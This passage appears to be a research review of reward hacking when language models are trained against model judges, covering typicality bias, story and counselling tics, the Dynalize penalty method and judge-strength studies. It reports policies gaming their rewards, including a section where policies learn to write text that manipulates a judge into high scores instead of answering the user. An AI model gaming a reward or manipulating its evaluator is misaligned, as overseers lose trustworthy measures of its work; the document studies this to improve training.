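The judge can't correct this, because it scores one text at a time and gives a held breath the same half point in the fiftieth story as in the first. Baldo and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins with "Okay", which is harmless once but a fault when most replies begin that way. GRPO compares the stories in a group, but only by their scores. If all 16 contain the line, the bonus raises the group's mean by half a point and cancels out of the advantages.

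A reward that penalises repetition has to compare a text with others. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) describes two such rewards. One multiplies a response's quality by its average distance from the other responses in its group, measured with numerical representations of their meaning. The other multiplies quality by the share of the group that a trained classifier classifies as different from the response. Both compare only attempts at the same prompt, so neither detects a line that appears once in each of a thousand groups. Within a group, 16 stories with different settings and plots could still count as diverse even if they all contain the held breath.

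Larger patterns can escape such measures too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, tracked the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploited and amplified implicit preferences, as in the held-breath example, but for a type of opening rather than a phrase.

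### A judge that prefers the familiar

The held breath was rare before training, but a judge might instead generally prefer whatever is most usual. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it comes from the people who label preference data. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Because the bias is in the human choices, a reward model that reproduced those choices perfectly would have it too.

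They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a pretrained model, and write the judge's score as

$$R(y) = R_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the text's real quality and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) In the formula for the optimum, the second term becomes $\exp\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. This combines with the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ already there:

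$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes common texts even more likely relative to rare ones. When texts are equally good, the bias determines which one the policy favors, and with a large enough exponent the policy almost always writes the most probable one. In one illustration, a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

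To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average in relative typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. On all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

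They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so the pattern is not limited to human labels.

This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but weaker evidence that the preference is a mistake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may well be more predictable, so $\alpha$ could partly reflect real quality. The four additional comparisons do not control for quality. The datasets consist largely of summaries and general assistant answers, and readers may want more surprise from a story than from a summary.

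The estimate can't be put directly into the formula either. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is 500 times as large for a 500-token story. With $\beta = 0.1$, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, while converting it to whole-text terms first gives only about 1.01. Even the smaller exponent can matter, because long texts differ enormously in probability. It would roughly triple a story's odds against a rival whose average log-probability per token is 0.2 lower. But this is much less than the near-total collapse that an exponent of 6.7 would produce.

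The same paper measured the variety of poems at successive stages of training for Tulu 3, an open model with published checkpoints. The pretrained model's diversity score was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 10.8% after training on preference pairs. The second drop is consistent with typicality bias, though other effects of preference training could also have caused it. The first, larger drop came before any preference training, so a bias in preference data can't explain it.

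### Common favourites and rare ones

Typicality bias and a bonus for a particular phrase both reduce variety, but they favour different texts. The table shows the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ for three equally good stories that the reference model writes 60%, 38% and 2% of the time. It compares three judges: one with a typicality bias of $\alpha = 0.1$ (on whole-text log-probability), one that gives the rarest story a bonus of 0.5, and one with both.

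| Story | Reference model | Typicality bias | Bonus for C | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% | 15% | 64% |
| B | 38% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| C | 2% | 0.1% | 75% | 11% |

Typicality bias never changes which of several equally good texts are more common than others. Of three such texts, it makes the most common one more common and nearly eliminates the rarest. A bonus from the judge can make the rarest text the most common, although a typicality bias in the same judge will work against the bonus.

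The poems that Matthews and Hamilton collected contain possible examples of each pattern. All the models overused "light", as one might expect if models from different companies learned similar ideas of a typical poem and then exaggerated them. Only the Gemma 3 models favoured "plea". A general preference for familiar text doesn't easily explain this, but a bonus from one company's judge could, and so could that company's training examples.

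## Training runs in which stories converged on what the judge liked

Matthews and Hamilton could count "plea" in finished models, but they could not track how it became more common during training. That requires knowing which judge graded the policy, saving copies of the policy during training, and having each copy write for the same prompts. Baldo and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a policy that wrote short stories and a single reward model that graded them. By the end of the run, almost every story contained the word "galactic".

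### Training on the reward model's score alone

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Alibaba's open-weight model, which could already follow instructions. The judge was the reward model that Fein and colleagues had fitted to votes on Reddit stories, and the prompts came from the same forum, r/WritingPrompts. The 200 steps used 32 prompts each, or 6,400 in total, about half of the 12,414 available, so the policy had little chance to memorise a story for any one prompt.

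The outside evaluator was EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a benchmark that uses a language model to score stories. Each saved copy of the policy wrote 96 stories, and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 scored each story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria are faults, so the benchmark inverts those scores before averaging all the scores and rescaling the result to be out of 100.

The reward model's score rose throughout the run, while the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by step 200. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with their proxy and gold reward models. Part of the drop may be luck, since this was a single run and the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. But the checkpoints from the last 50 steps averaged 56.0, so the final score was not the only low one.

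The finding about "galactic" is harder to dispute because it relies on a word count rather than a judge. Baldo and colleagues counted the word in stories written for 971 prompts that the policy had never trained on. Many requests on r/WritingPrompts call for science fiction, so some uses of the word are expected, but this policy put it in nearly every story. GLM 5.2 scored each story separately, so the four-point fall in the EQ-Bench score reflects flaws in individual stories, not repetition across them.

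The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%, multiplying the odds by roughly 140. The half-point bonus had about as large an effect on the odds of the held breath. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns rewarded in the stories can carry over into the reasoning, because the policy writes each story with its reasoning in context. They consider this a problem in itself, because developers read such traces to check what a model is doing.

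### Why stories about galaxies might score well

Nobody moved a galactic story to a kitchen and scored both versions, so the run doesn't prove that the theme itself earned extra points. The theme could have spread because it appeared alongside something else that earned them, as the present tense appeared alongside the held breath.

The features that Fein and colleagues found to predict the Reddit votes give a few hints. Reflection on how an unusual or reality-altering event affects someone counted slightly in a story's favour, which suits a cosmic plot. But long passages of world-building counted slightly against it, and so did dialogue that mostly delivers exposition, and the trained policies produced a good deal of both. If those small effects are real, the reward model was paying for things that its own voters mildly disliked. (They may not be very informative, since the whole set of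 features predicted only 61% of the votes.)

Length is a more likely cause. Fein and colleagues had dropped every story over 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, and the stories in their test set averaged 550. Stories from the training runs went past 2,000 and even 2,500 words. The reward model had no human votes on stories that long, so it was extrapolating when it scored them. Fein and colleagues had balanced the data for length, which stops a reward model from learning that the longer of two short stories is usually better but doesn't teach it when a story is too long.

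### Fifteen patterns and when they turned up

A second run, with the same policy, prompts and reward model, produced a fuller list of the faults that the reward model let through or encouraged. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 read a sample of the new stories and looked for faults in the higher-scoring ones. The table gives the step at which each fault went on the list, with examples from GLM 5.2's descriptions.

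| Step | Pattern | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Circular pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters trade dramatic lines that contradict each other or go nowhere |
| 15 | Garbled text | Stray Chinese characters and malformed words in mid-sentence |
| 25, 45 | Excessive length | Over 2,000 words (later 2,500), with extra scenes and repeated epilogues |
| 30 | Length with plot repetition | One villain or confrontation after another, all making the same point |
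| 40 | Cosmic escalation | A sheep turns out to be the anchor that saves a continent from destruction |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogue | Several paragraphs of reflection after the ending, then a poetic last line |
| 55 | Dialogue as philosophical treatise | A god explains the nature of destruction at length |
| 85 | World as metaphor | An entire society, built around toothpaste for instance, stands for one emotional lesson |
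| 90 | Prompt line as refrain | A sentence from the prompt comes back word for word |
| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or sceptic gives in after one short speech, often in tears |
| 100 | Transformation of society | The hero founds a movement that changes the world over decades |
| 110 | Swapped names | A cereal mascot called Toby becomes "the Tiger" |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | Someone arrives to explain that the hero's guilty act secretly saved many lives |
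| 175 | Documents in the text | Blocks of system logs or ledger entries interrupt the prose |
| 180 | Chained revelations | Each explanation prompts a question that prompts another explanation |

Several of these stories have nearly the same plot. An ordinary person or sheep turns out to have cosmic importance, the doubters weep and convert, society changes, and the story ends with an epilogue about what it all meant.

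The step numbers show when GLM 5.2 identified each fault. It could add only one fault per round, so the conversions listed at step 95 may have been common long before then. Its instructions also mentioned length inflation and formulaic openers and closers as typical things to look for, which makes it less surprising that length comes up three times.

The reward model probably did not favour some of the entries. Training on Reddit votes seems unlikely to make a model reward stray Chinese characters. More likely, the model penalised them too little. If it also overrated long stories, then faults that become more frequent with length, such as garbled words and muddled names, would show up in the higher-scoring stories.

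### Dynalize, or subtracting penalties during training

The list was there to change the reward. Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize, and it works like this:

1. Every five steps GLM 5.2 gets 32 stories from the previous batch, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores. Labels show which of them beat their group's average.
2. It describes a fault that recurs in the higher-scoring stories for at least two prompts, and words it so that a reader could check for it in one story alone. A second pass throws the description out if an existing penalty already covers it.
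3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new story against all the current penalties.
4. The program drops a penalty when none of the sampled stories triggers it any more.

The reward for a story $y$ written for prompt $x$ becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ the list of penalties in force at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the story shows fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Suppose the reward model gives 12.4 to a story with a cosmic escalation and a sentimental epilogue and 11.8 to a plainer one. Two penalties bring the first story down to 11.4, and the plainer story now wins. If it had only the epilogue, it would keep 11.9 and still come out ahead, so a penalty of fixed size can fail to offset a large enough bonus.

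A penalty also works only while some stories lack the pattern. If ten of 16 stories have the epilogue, the penalty alone gives those ten an advantage of −0.19 and the other six +0.31. If all 16 have it, the penalty cancels out of the advantages, as the held-breath bonus did. A penalty for the galactic theme would have had little effect at the end of the first run, when almost every story had it. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that Dynalize can't act until a pattern appears in the policy's texts.

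Dynalize supplements an ordinary judge with a reader that sees stories for 16 unrelated prompts side by side and can notice that they resemble each other. This advantage is partly lost because the model that applies the penalties still reads one story at a time. It can't check whether too many stories are about galaxies, so the penalty has to treat cosmic stakes as a fault wherever they occur, including in a story that needs them. Refrains, allegories and documents inside the text are also ordinary literary devices, and a blanket half-point penalty applies to good uses as well as bad ones unless it is worded narrowly enough to exclude the good ones.

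The table compares the two runs.

| | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Best EQ-Bench score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average EQ-Bench score, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| EQ-Bench score at step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward model score, steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The two evaluators rank the runs in opposite orders. The reward model scored the first run 1.26 points higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that readers would choose its story about 78% of the time. GLM 5.2 scored that run almost six points lower than the other at the end.

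Dynalize finished 1.6 points below its best score, while the run without penalties finished 4.1 points below its best. Since a best score always includes some luck, the 1.6-point drop could reflect a slow decline or none. The length penalty is a minor sign that the faults can return, since it was added to the list at step 25, lapsed, and had to be added again at step 45.

### Counselling replies that begin with "Okay"

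Baldo and colleagues ran the same comparison on counselling instead of fiction, with the policy writing the counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The outside evaluator, MindEval, uses a language model to rate whole simulated ten-turn conversations from 1 to 6. When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, its MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the reward model's score kept rising. With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

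Replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. They multiplied in the same way in the Dynalize run until a penalty explicitly covered them. So the penalty model, like a person reading a few groups, detected the habit only once it was well established.

One patient, worried about a grandfather, writes that all they can do is pray. The policy trained on the reward model alone answers "Okay, I hear you", restates the patient's troubles, and asks whether to talk about something else or keep going. The Dynalize policy asks what the patient is praying about. By the end of training, more than 90% of the first policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 faults found in the counselling run. Its replies averaged more than four faults each, compared with under two for Dynalize.

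One of the five qualities MindEval rates is natural wording, free of repeated phrases and templates. That rating fell from 3.29 to 2.52 between the peak and the end of training without penalties, while the other four fell by 0.25 or less, so repetition and formulaic wording account for about half of the total decline. MindEval could detect this because its judge reads ten turns at once and can see when words such as "Okay" recur across them, a check that EQ-Bench lacks.

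The same reasoning suggests a simple fix: giving the reward model the policy's earlier replies during training. Baldo and colleagues tried this by having the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, while the reward model scored each reply using the conversation so far. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward model's score climbed. Many of the faults were familiar, such as several questions in one reply. A reward model given the earlier replies can penalize repetition only if it has learned to, and this one was trained on judgments of single replies.

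### Retraining the reward model on its own mistakes

A more thorough repair is to correct the reward model's errors with new training data. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the list of faults Dynalize had produced and the thousands of replies that showed them. Each pair contained two replies to the same conversation. The preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

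After 15,000 corrections, the reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. A new policy then exploited it, and the policy's MindEval scores rose and fell as before. Nobody could have told from accuracy alone whether the corrections had made the reward model harder to exploit.

Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 faults found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some are clearly new, such as sometimes closing a conversation with a bare "Night." and praising patients' remarks as "really useful". Others look like repeats. A penalty for stacked multi-part questions appears in both lists under the same title. Restating the patient's words before a question, offering menus of options and lecturing on the clinical rationale also recur. Retraining seems to have left some of the old weaknesses in place and introduced new ones.

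The correction may have caused the one-word goodbyes. Most of the original penalties were for replies judged too long or too elaborate, so the penalty-free reply in each new pair would usually have been the shorter one. A reward model could learn from such pairs to favor short replies. This is a guess, but it would be the same kind of error that led reward models to overrate jargon.

The old reward model had chosen the winners in the new pairs, so the pairs also reflected its preferences. Pairs picked by psychologists might have worked better. The result counts against one low-effort way of repairing a reward model, but doesn't show that every way would fail.

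### The same model wrote the penalties and marked the stories

In the fiction experiment, GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties that shaped the Dynalize policy and also gave the EQ-Bench marks that showed the policy had improved. If GLM 5.2 rated stories with epilogues lower than readers did, its penalties would train the policy to leave epilogues out, and the policy's marks would rise whether or not readers enjoyed the stories more. Some of the 5.7-point lead at step 200 could come from this.

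Baldo and colleagues checked for this by having two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, Dynalize was ahead under all three judges, by 0.45 with GLM 5.2, 0.46 with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek. If the result had come from GLM 5.2's particular preferences, its margin should have been the largest, but it was the smallest, which is reassuring about counselling. They report no such check for the stories, where taste matters more, and no human ratings for either task. Heilig's experiments with literary nonsense also suggest that models from different companies can share a preference that people don't have.

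The fall from 58.9 to 54.8 does not have this weakness, because that run used no penalties and GLM 5.2 had no part in the training. The evidence that the reward model misdirected the policy is therefore stronger than the evidence for how well Dynalize corrects the problem.

Surge AI argues that EQ-Bench and other popular leaderboards fail to measure what readers value, though the company sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the matter. Even if EQ-Bench is a poor guide to small differences between good stories, a policy that writes about galaxies whatever the request is bad by almost any reasonable standard.

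### Stock openings and impressive words in LongWriter-Zero

A rising score from outside evaluators doesn't rule out tics. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write texts of thousands of words. It did well on nearly every measure they tried, but they still list three ways in which it gamed its rewards.

The policy sometimes opened stories with phrases like "Early morning...", because such openings reliably scored well. It also added unnecessary sophisticated-sounding terms, since the reward model for writing quality had a mild bias towards them. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a similar preference for jargon, but here the policy learned to exploit it during training. The policy also repeated passages with slight changes of wording.

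The stock openings and the impressive words come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, but the repetition probably comes from the length reward, which is calculated without a model's judgment. Wu and colleagues averaged three advantages, one from the reward model for writing, one for format and one for length. The length reward is 1 for a text within the expected range. Below the range, it is the text's length divided by the lower limit. For an essay with a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, a text of 1,350 words gets 0.5, and the same text written out twice gets 1. A format check penalised overlapping passages to prevent this, but the policy learned to vary the wording enough to avoid the penalty.

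They also set the KL penalty's coefficient to zero. Under the formula for the optimum, the only limit on how far a habit that earns a small bonus can spread is then the length of the run, which was 150 steps. Wu and colleagues say that the habits were occasional and that their checks removed most of the most frequent ones, but they give no counts, such as how many stories began in the early morning.

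The final model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a benchmark of mostly professional writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. Its weakest field was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and trailed DeepSeek-R1. It came first on Arena-Write, the project's own test, but the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model used to build the reward model. Comparisons by GPT-4.1 and by three human annotators were more independent, and both favoured it. The same training that introduced the tics therefore also produced texts that people and other models preferred.

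One of the showcase examples is a ghost story written for a request that asked for clear logic. The narrator remembers a childhood in the rocking chair with "my mom's hands on my shoulders", but a paragraph later the reader learns that the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The story is also full of similes. The door creaks like a dying man's gasp, the house feels like a lung, the fridge hums like an insect, and the bars of the crib have rusted like old teeth. A single story can't show what the reward model favoured, but striking similes in an inconsistent plot are what one would expect from a judge that scores polish more reliably than sense.

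### Jokes for GPT-4.1

The smallest of these experiments shows most clearly how the wording of a grading prompt can steer the collapse. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 scoring them.

With the first prompt, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. This looks like the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, although a classic joke may also be funnier than anything an 8-billion-parameter model can invent.

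The next prompt had a more detailed rubric that gave credit for originality. Qwen quickly switched to absurdities and began adding a "bonus joke" at the end. One entry, helped by a bonus joke with a tiny alien spaceship in it, scored 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, which the post's author thought undeserved. The new rubric had replaced one kind of repetition with another. Each joke was unusual compared with the jokes people tell, but the jokes resembled each other, and GPT-4.1 graded them one at a time.

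In a third prompt, the author again asked GPT-4.1 how funny the joke was, and told it to take originality into account. Qwen then produced jokes about people swindled by the devil, including one about a timeshare in hell. The author restarted training from an earlier saved copy, and after a few hours the winning joke began with a cat and a laser pointer and wandered through wizardry, a "Realm of Snacks" and unionised mice to a message on LinkedIn. Nobody had asked Qwen for anything absurd or oddly profound, and the author concluded that it had learned what GPT-4.1 would score highly.

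The only outside evaluators were the author, who did not find the winning joke funny, and the post's readers, who mostly agreed. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate the joke, and it gave 6 out of 10. When the reader added that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty, Claude lowered its score to 3 and fairly explained why the joke doesn't work. Another reader got Claude to point out that the joke was disjointed, but it still gave a 7. A judge can evidently identify a fault and leave it out of the score, and reinforcement learning trains the policy only on the score.

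Another explanation for the subject matter, from a further comment, is that Qwen may tend to write about hell and cats. The restart gives this some support. With the same judge, training produced stories about the devil the first time and a cat the second, so GPT-4.1's preferences can't have determined the topic alone. They better explain the absurdity, which persisted after the restart. GRPO may have reinforced whatever topic Qwen happened to write about early on that scored well.

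## Whether a stronger judge prevents exploitation

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies learned to exploit every kind of judge it tested. It compared judges of several sizes, with and without reasoning and with and without rubrics, and found that size and reasoning brought some gains. A stronger judge might therefore improve on the reward model that Baldo and colleagues used for fiction, which has only 8 billion parameters and scores a story without reasoning about it first. In their counselling experiment, retraining the reward model on its own mistakes did not stop the next policy from exploiting it.

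### A standard judge and its imitators

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a model in place of human readers. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first, and were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. A later round of reinforcement learning mainly fixed badly formatted verdicts.

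Liu and colleagues then trained the policies, three small models that could already follow instructions (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). They used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with one judge per run. The standard judge took no part in training but scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests as training progressed.

### Larger judges delayed exploitation

The runs with judges that did not reason followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against. Their scores from the standard judge rose and then fell, whichever judge was used in training.

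Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak before it, so a developer who stops at the peak gets a better policy from a larger judge. But the developer can't find the peak from the training judge's score, because that score keeps rising.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar benefit from size in mathematics, where code can check the answers. After 100 steps of training a half-billion-parameter policy, a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the policy's wrong answers. The 3-billion judge accepted 86% and the 7-billion judge 47%. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other model families accepted 76% and 89%, so size was not the only factor. Training with even the best of these judges did not measurably improve the policy's accuracy on new problems. However, rewarding correct answers directly gave no clear improvement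 either with a policy this small.

Adding a KL penalty did not prevent exploitation when Liu and colleagues tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. The standard judge's score fell in a similar way each time. But even 0.1 is a weak penalty on this scale. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of one point, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of an output that scores one point higher by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A much heavier penalty might work, but only by stopping the policy from learning much at all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, for policies trained to give medical advice, raising the penalty restored the quality of the answers only once learning had stopped.

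Rubrics did not prevent exploitation either. The standard judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both while learning to score and while grading the policies.

### Agreement on fixed texts is a poor guide

Before using these judges for training, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each one agreed with the standard judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares these figures with how the standard judge later rated the policies.

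| Training judge | Agreement | Standard judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.10 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.99 | Low by the end |
| 8B, short imitated reasoning | 79.88 | Low by the end |
| 8B, medium imitated reasoning | 85.99 | Mixed |
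| 4B, long imitated reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, long imitated reasoning | 89.34 | High |

Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, 89.72, scored poorly with the standard judge, while those trained with the judge at 89.34 scored highly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point but had opposite results. Longer reasoning was associated with better results but took more compute. Short reasoning averaged 43 tokens per verdict and long reasoning averaged 982, and Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run a reasoning judge as to train the policy.

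Testing a judge on fixed texts can mislead because the policy did not write them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, reward models score only the current policy's outputs, which may differ greatly from those in a benchmark. A judge can be right about almost every ordinary answer and still give full marks to an odd kind of answer that no benchmark contains.

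A policy is also more likely to find such a flaw if it often produces that kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply this frequency by the share of such answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and call the product exposure. Suppose the policy writes one bad pattern once in 100,000 answers, and the judge always accepts it. The policy writes another once in 100 answers, and the judge accepts it half the time. At the start of training, the second pattern earns 500 times as many undeserved rewards, so GRPO has far more chances to reinforce it.

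Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, after fine-tuning the policy to produce various degenerate answer patterns often enough to matter. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Higher overall accuracy did not always make a judge harder to exploit. On hard problems, policies exploited a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but a related 93.3%-accurate judge in only one of three. This comparison covers only six runs, but the more accurate judge also accepted the degenerate patterns more often, which would explain the difference.

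Training with a less accurate judge can produce a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers in medicine and science against rubrics, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings probably did better because they produced fewer ties, and GRPO can't learn from answers that all have the same score.

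The judge's accuracy still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared four graders for training a model to operate a phone. The model trained with the most accurate grader, a rule-based checker that was right 94.6% of the time, completed 54.6% of the easier tasks. The one trained with GPT-5-mini, which was right 92.2% of the time, completed 45.4%, and those trained with the two judges that were right 88.8% of the time completed fewer. Unlike a story, though, a phone task usually has a definite outcome.

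### High scores from manipulating the judge

Training policies against the judges with long imitated reasoning seemed to work at first. The standard judge's scores for these policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The training judge's scores rose too, so the usual test for reward hacking would not have detected a problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to write text that manipulates a model judge into giving a high score, instead of doing what the user had asked. The Llama policy did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected, so its output had also collapsed to a single strategy for unrelated requests. The judge's instructions already said to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor, and rewriting those instructions several times did not help.

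The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with a different judge, prompts and scoring method. On its 250 creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put an 8-billion-parameter model level with DeepSeek-R1 and ahead of Gemini 2.5, among much larger models that wrote real responses. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics. Those prompts used a stronger opponent, so the lower score does not prove that creative writing is easier to fake. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

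Liu and colleagues found that imitating the standard judge's reasoning was essential to the high scores. This is probably because the imitators also picked up its blind spots, so a policy that exploited a close imitator found errors that the standard judge shared. The standard judge marked down policies that exploited a cruder judge because they relied on errors it did not make. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 played no part in the training and also overrated the outputs. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

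### What a second model can miss

A model used as the outside evaluator can therefore miss reward hacking, although a falling score from it is still good evidence of the problem. Such an evaluator can also miss much milder faults. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a known feature to a judge's score and trained Qwen3-4B on the result. When the bonus was for answers that praised themselves, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, however, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. It scored lower on a writing benchmark, at 3.9 compared with 4.4, so whether the damage is detected depends on the evaluator.

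Using several models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. No way of averaging the votes can correct an error that every judge makes. Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, and that more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors.

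The judge is usually stronger than the policy, which creates another problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. That finding comes from questions with right answers. In fiction, the equivalent would be a judge that rewards the word "quiet" because it would have used the same word.

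### When the judge misapplies a rubric

A rubric replaces a single mark with narrower questions, which should let a developer see which criteria a policy has satisfied. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works in medicine and science, and they distinguish two faults. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters.

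Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four runs, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues used as their standard) for each of two subjects. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

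| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Peak score on HealthBench, medicine | 0.293 | 0.319 |
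| Last score on HealthBench, medicine | 0.277 | 0.316 |

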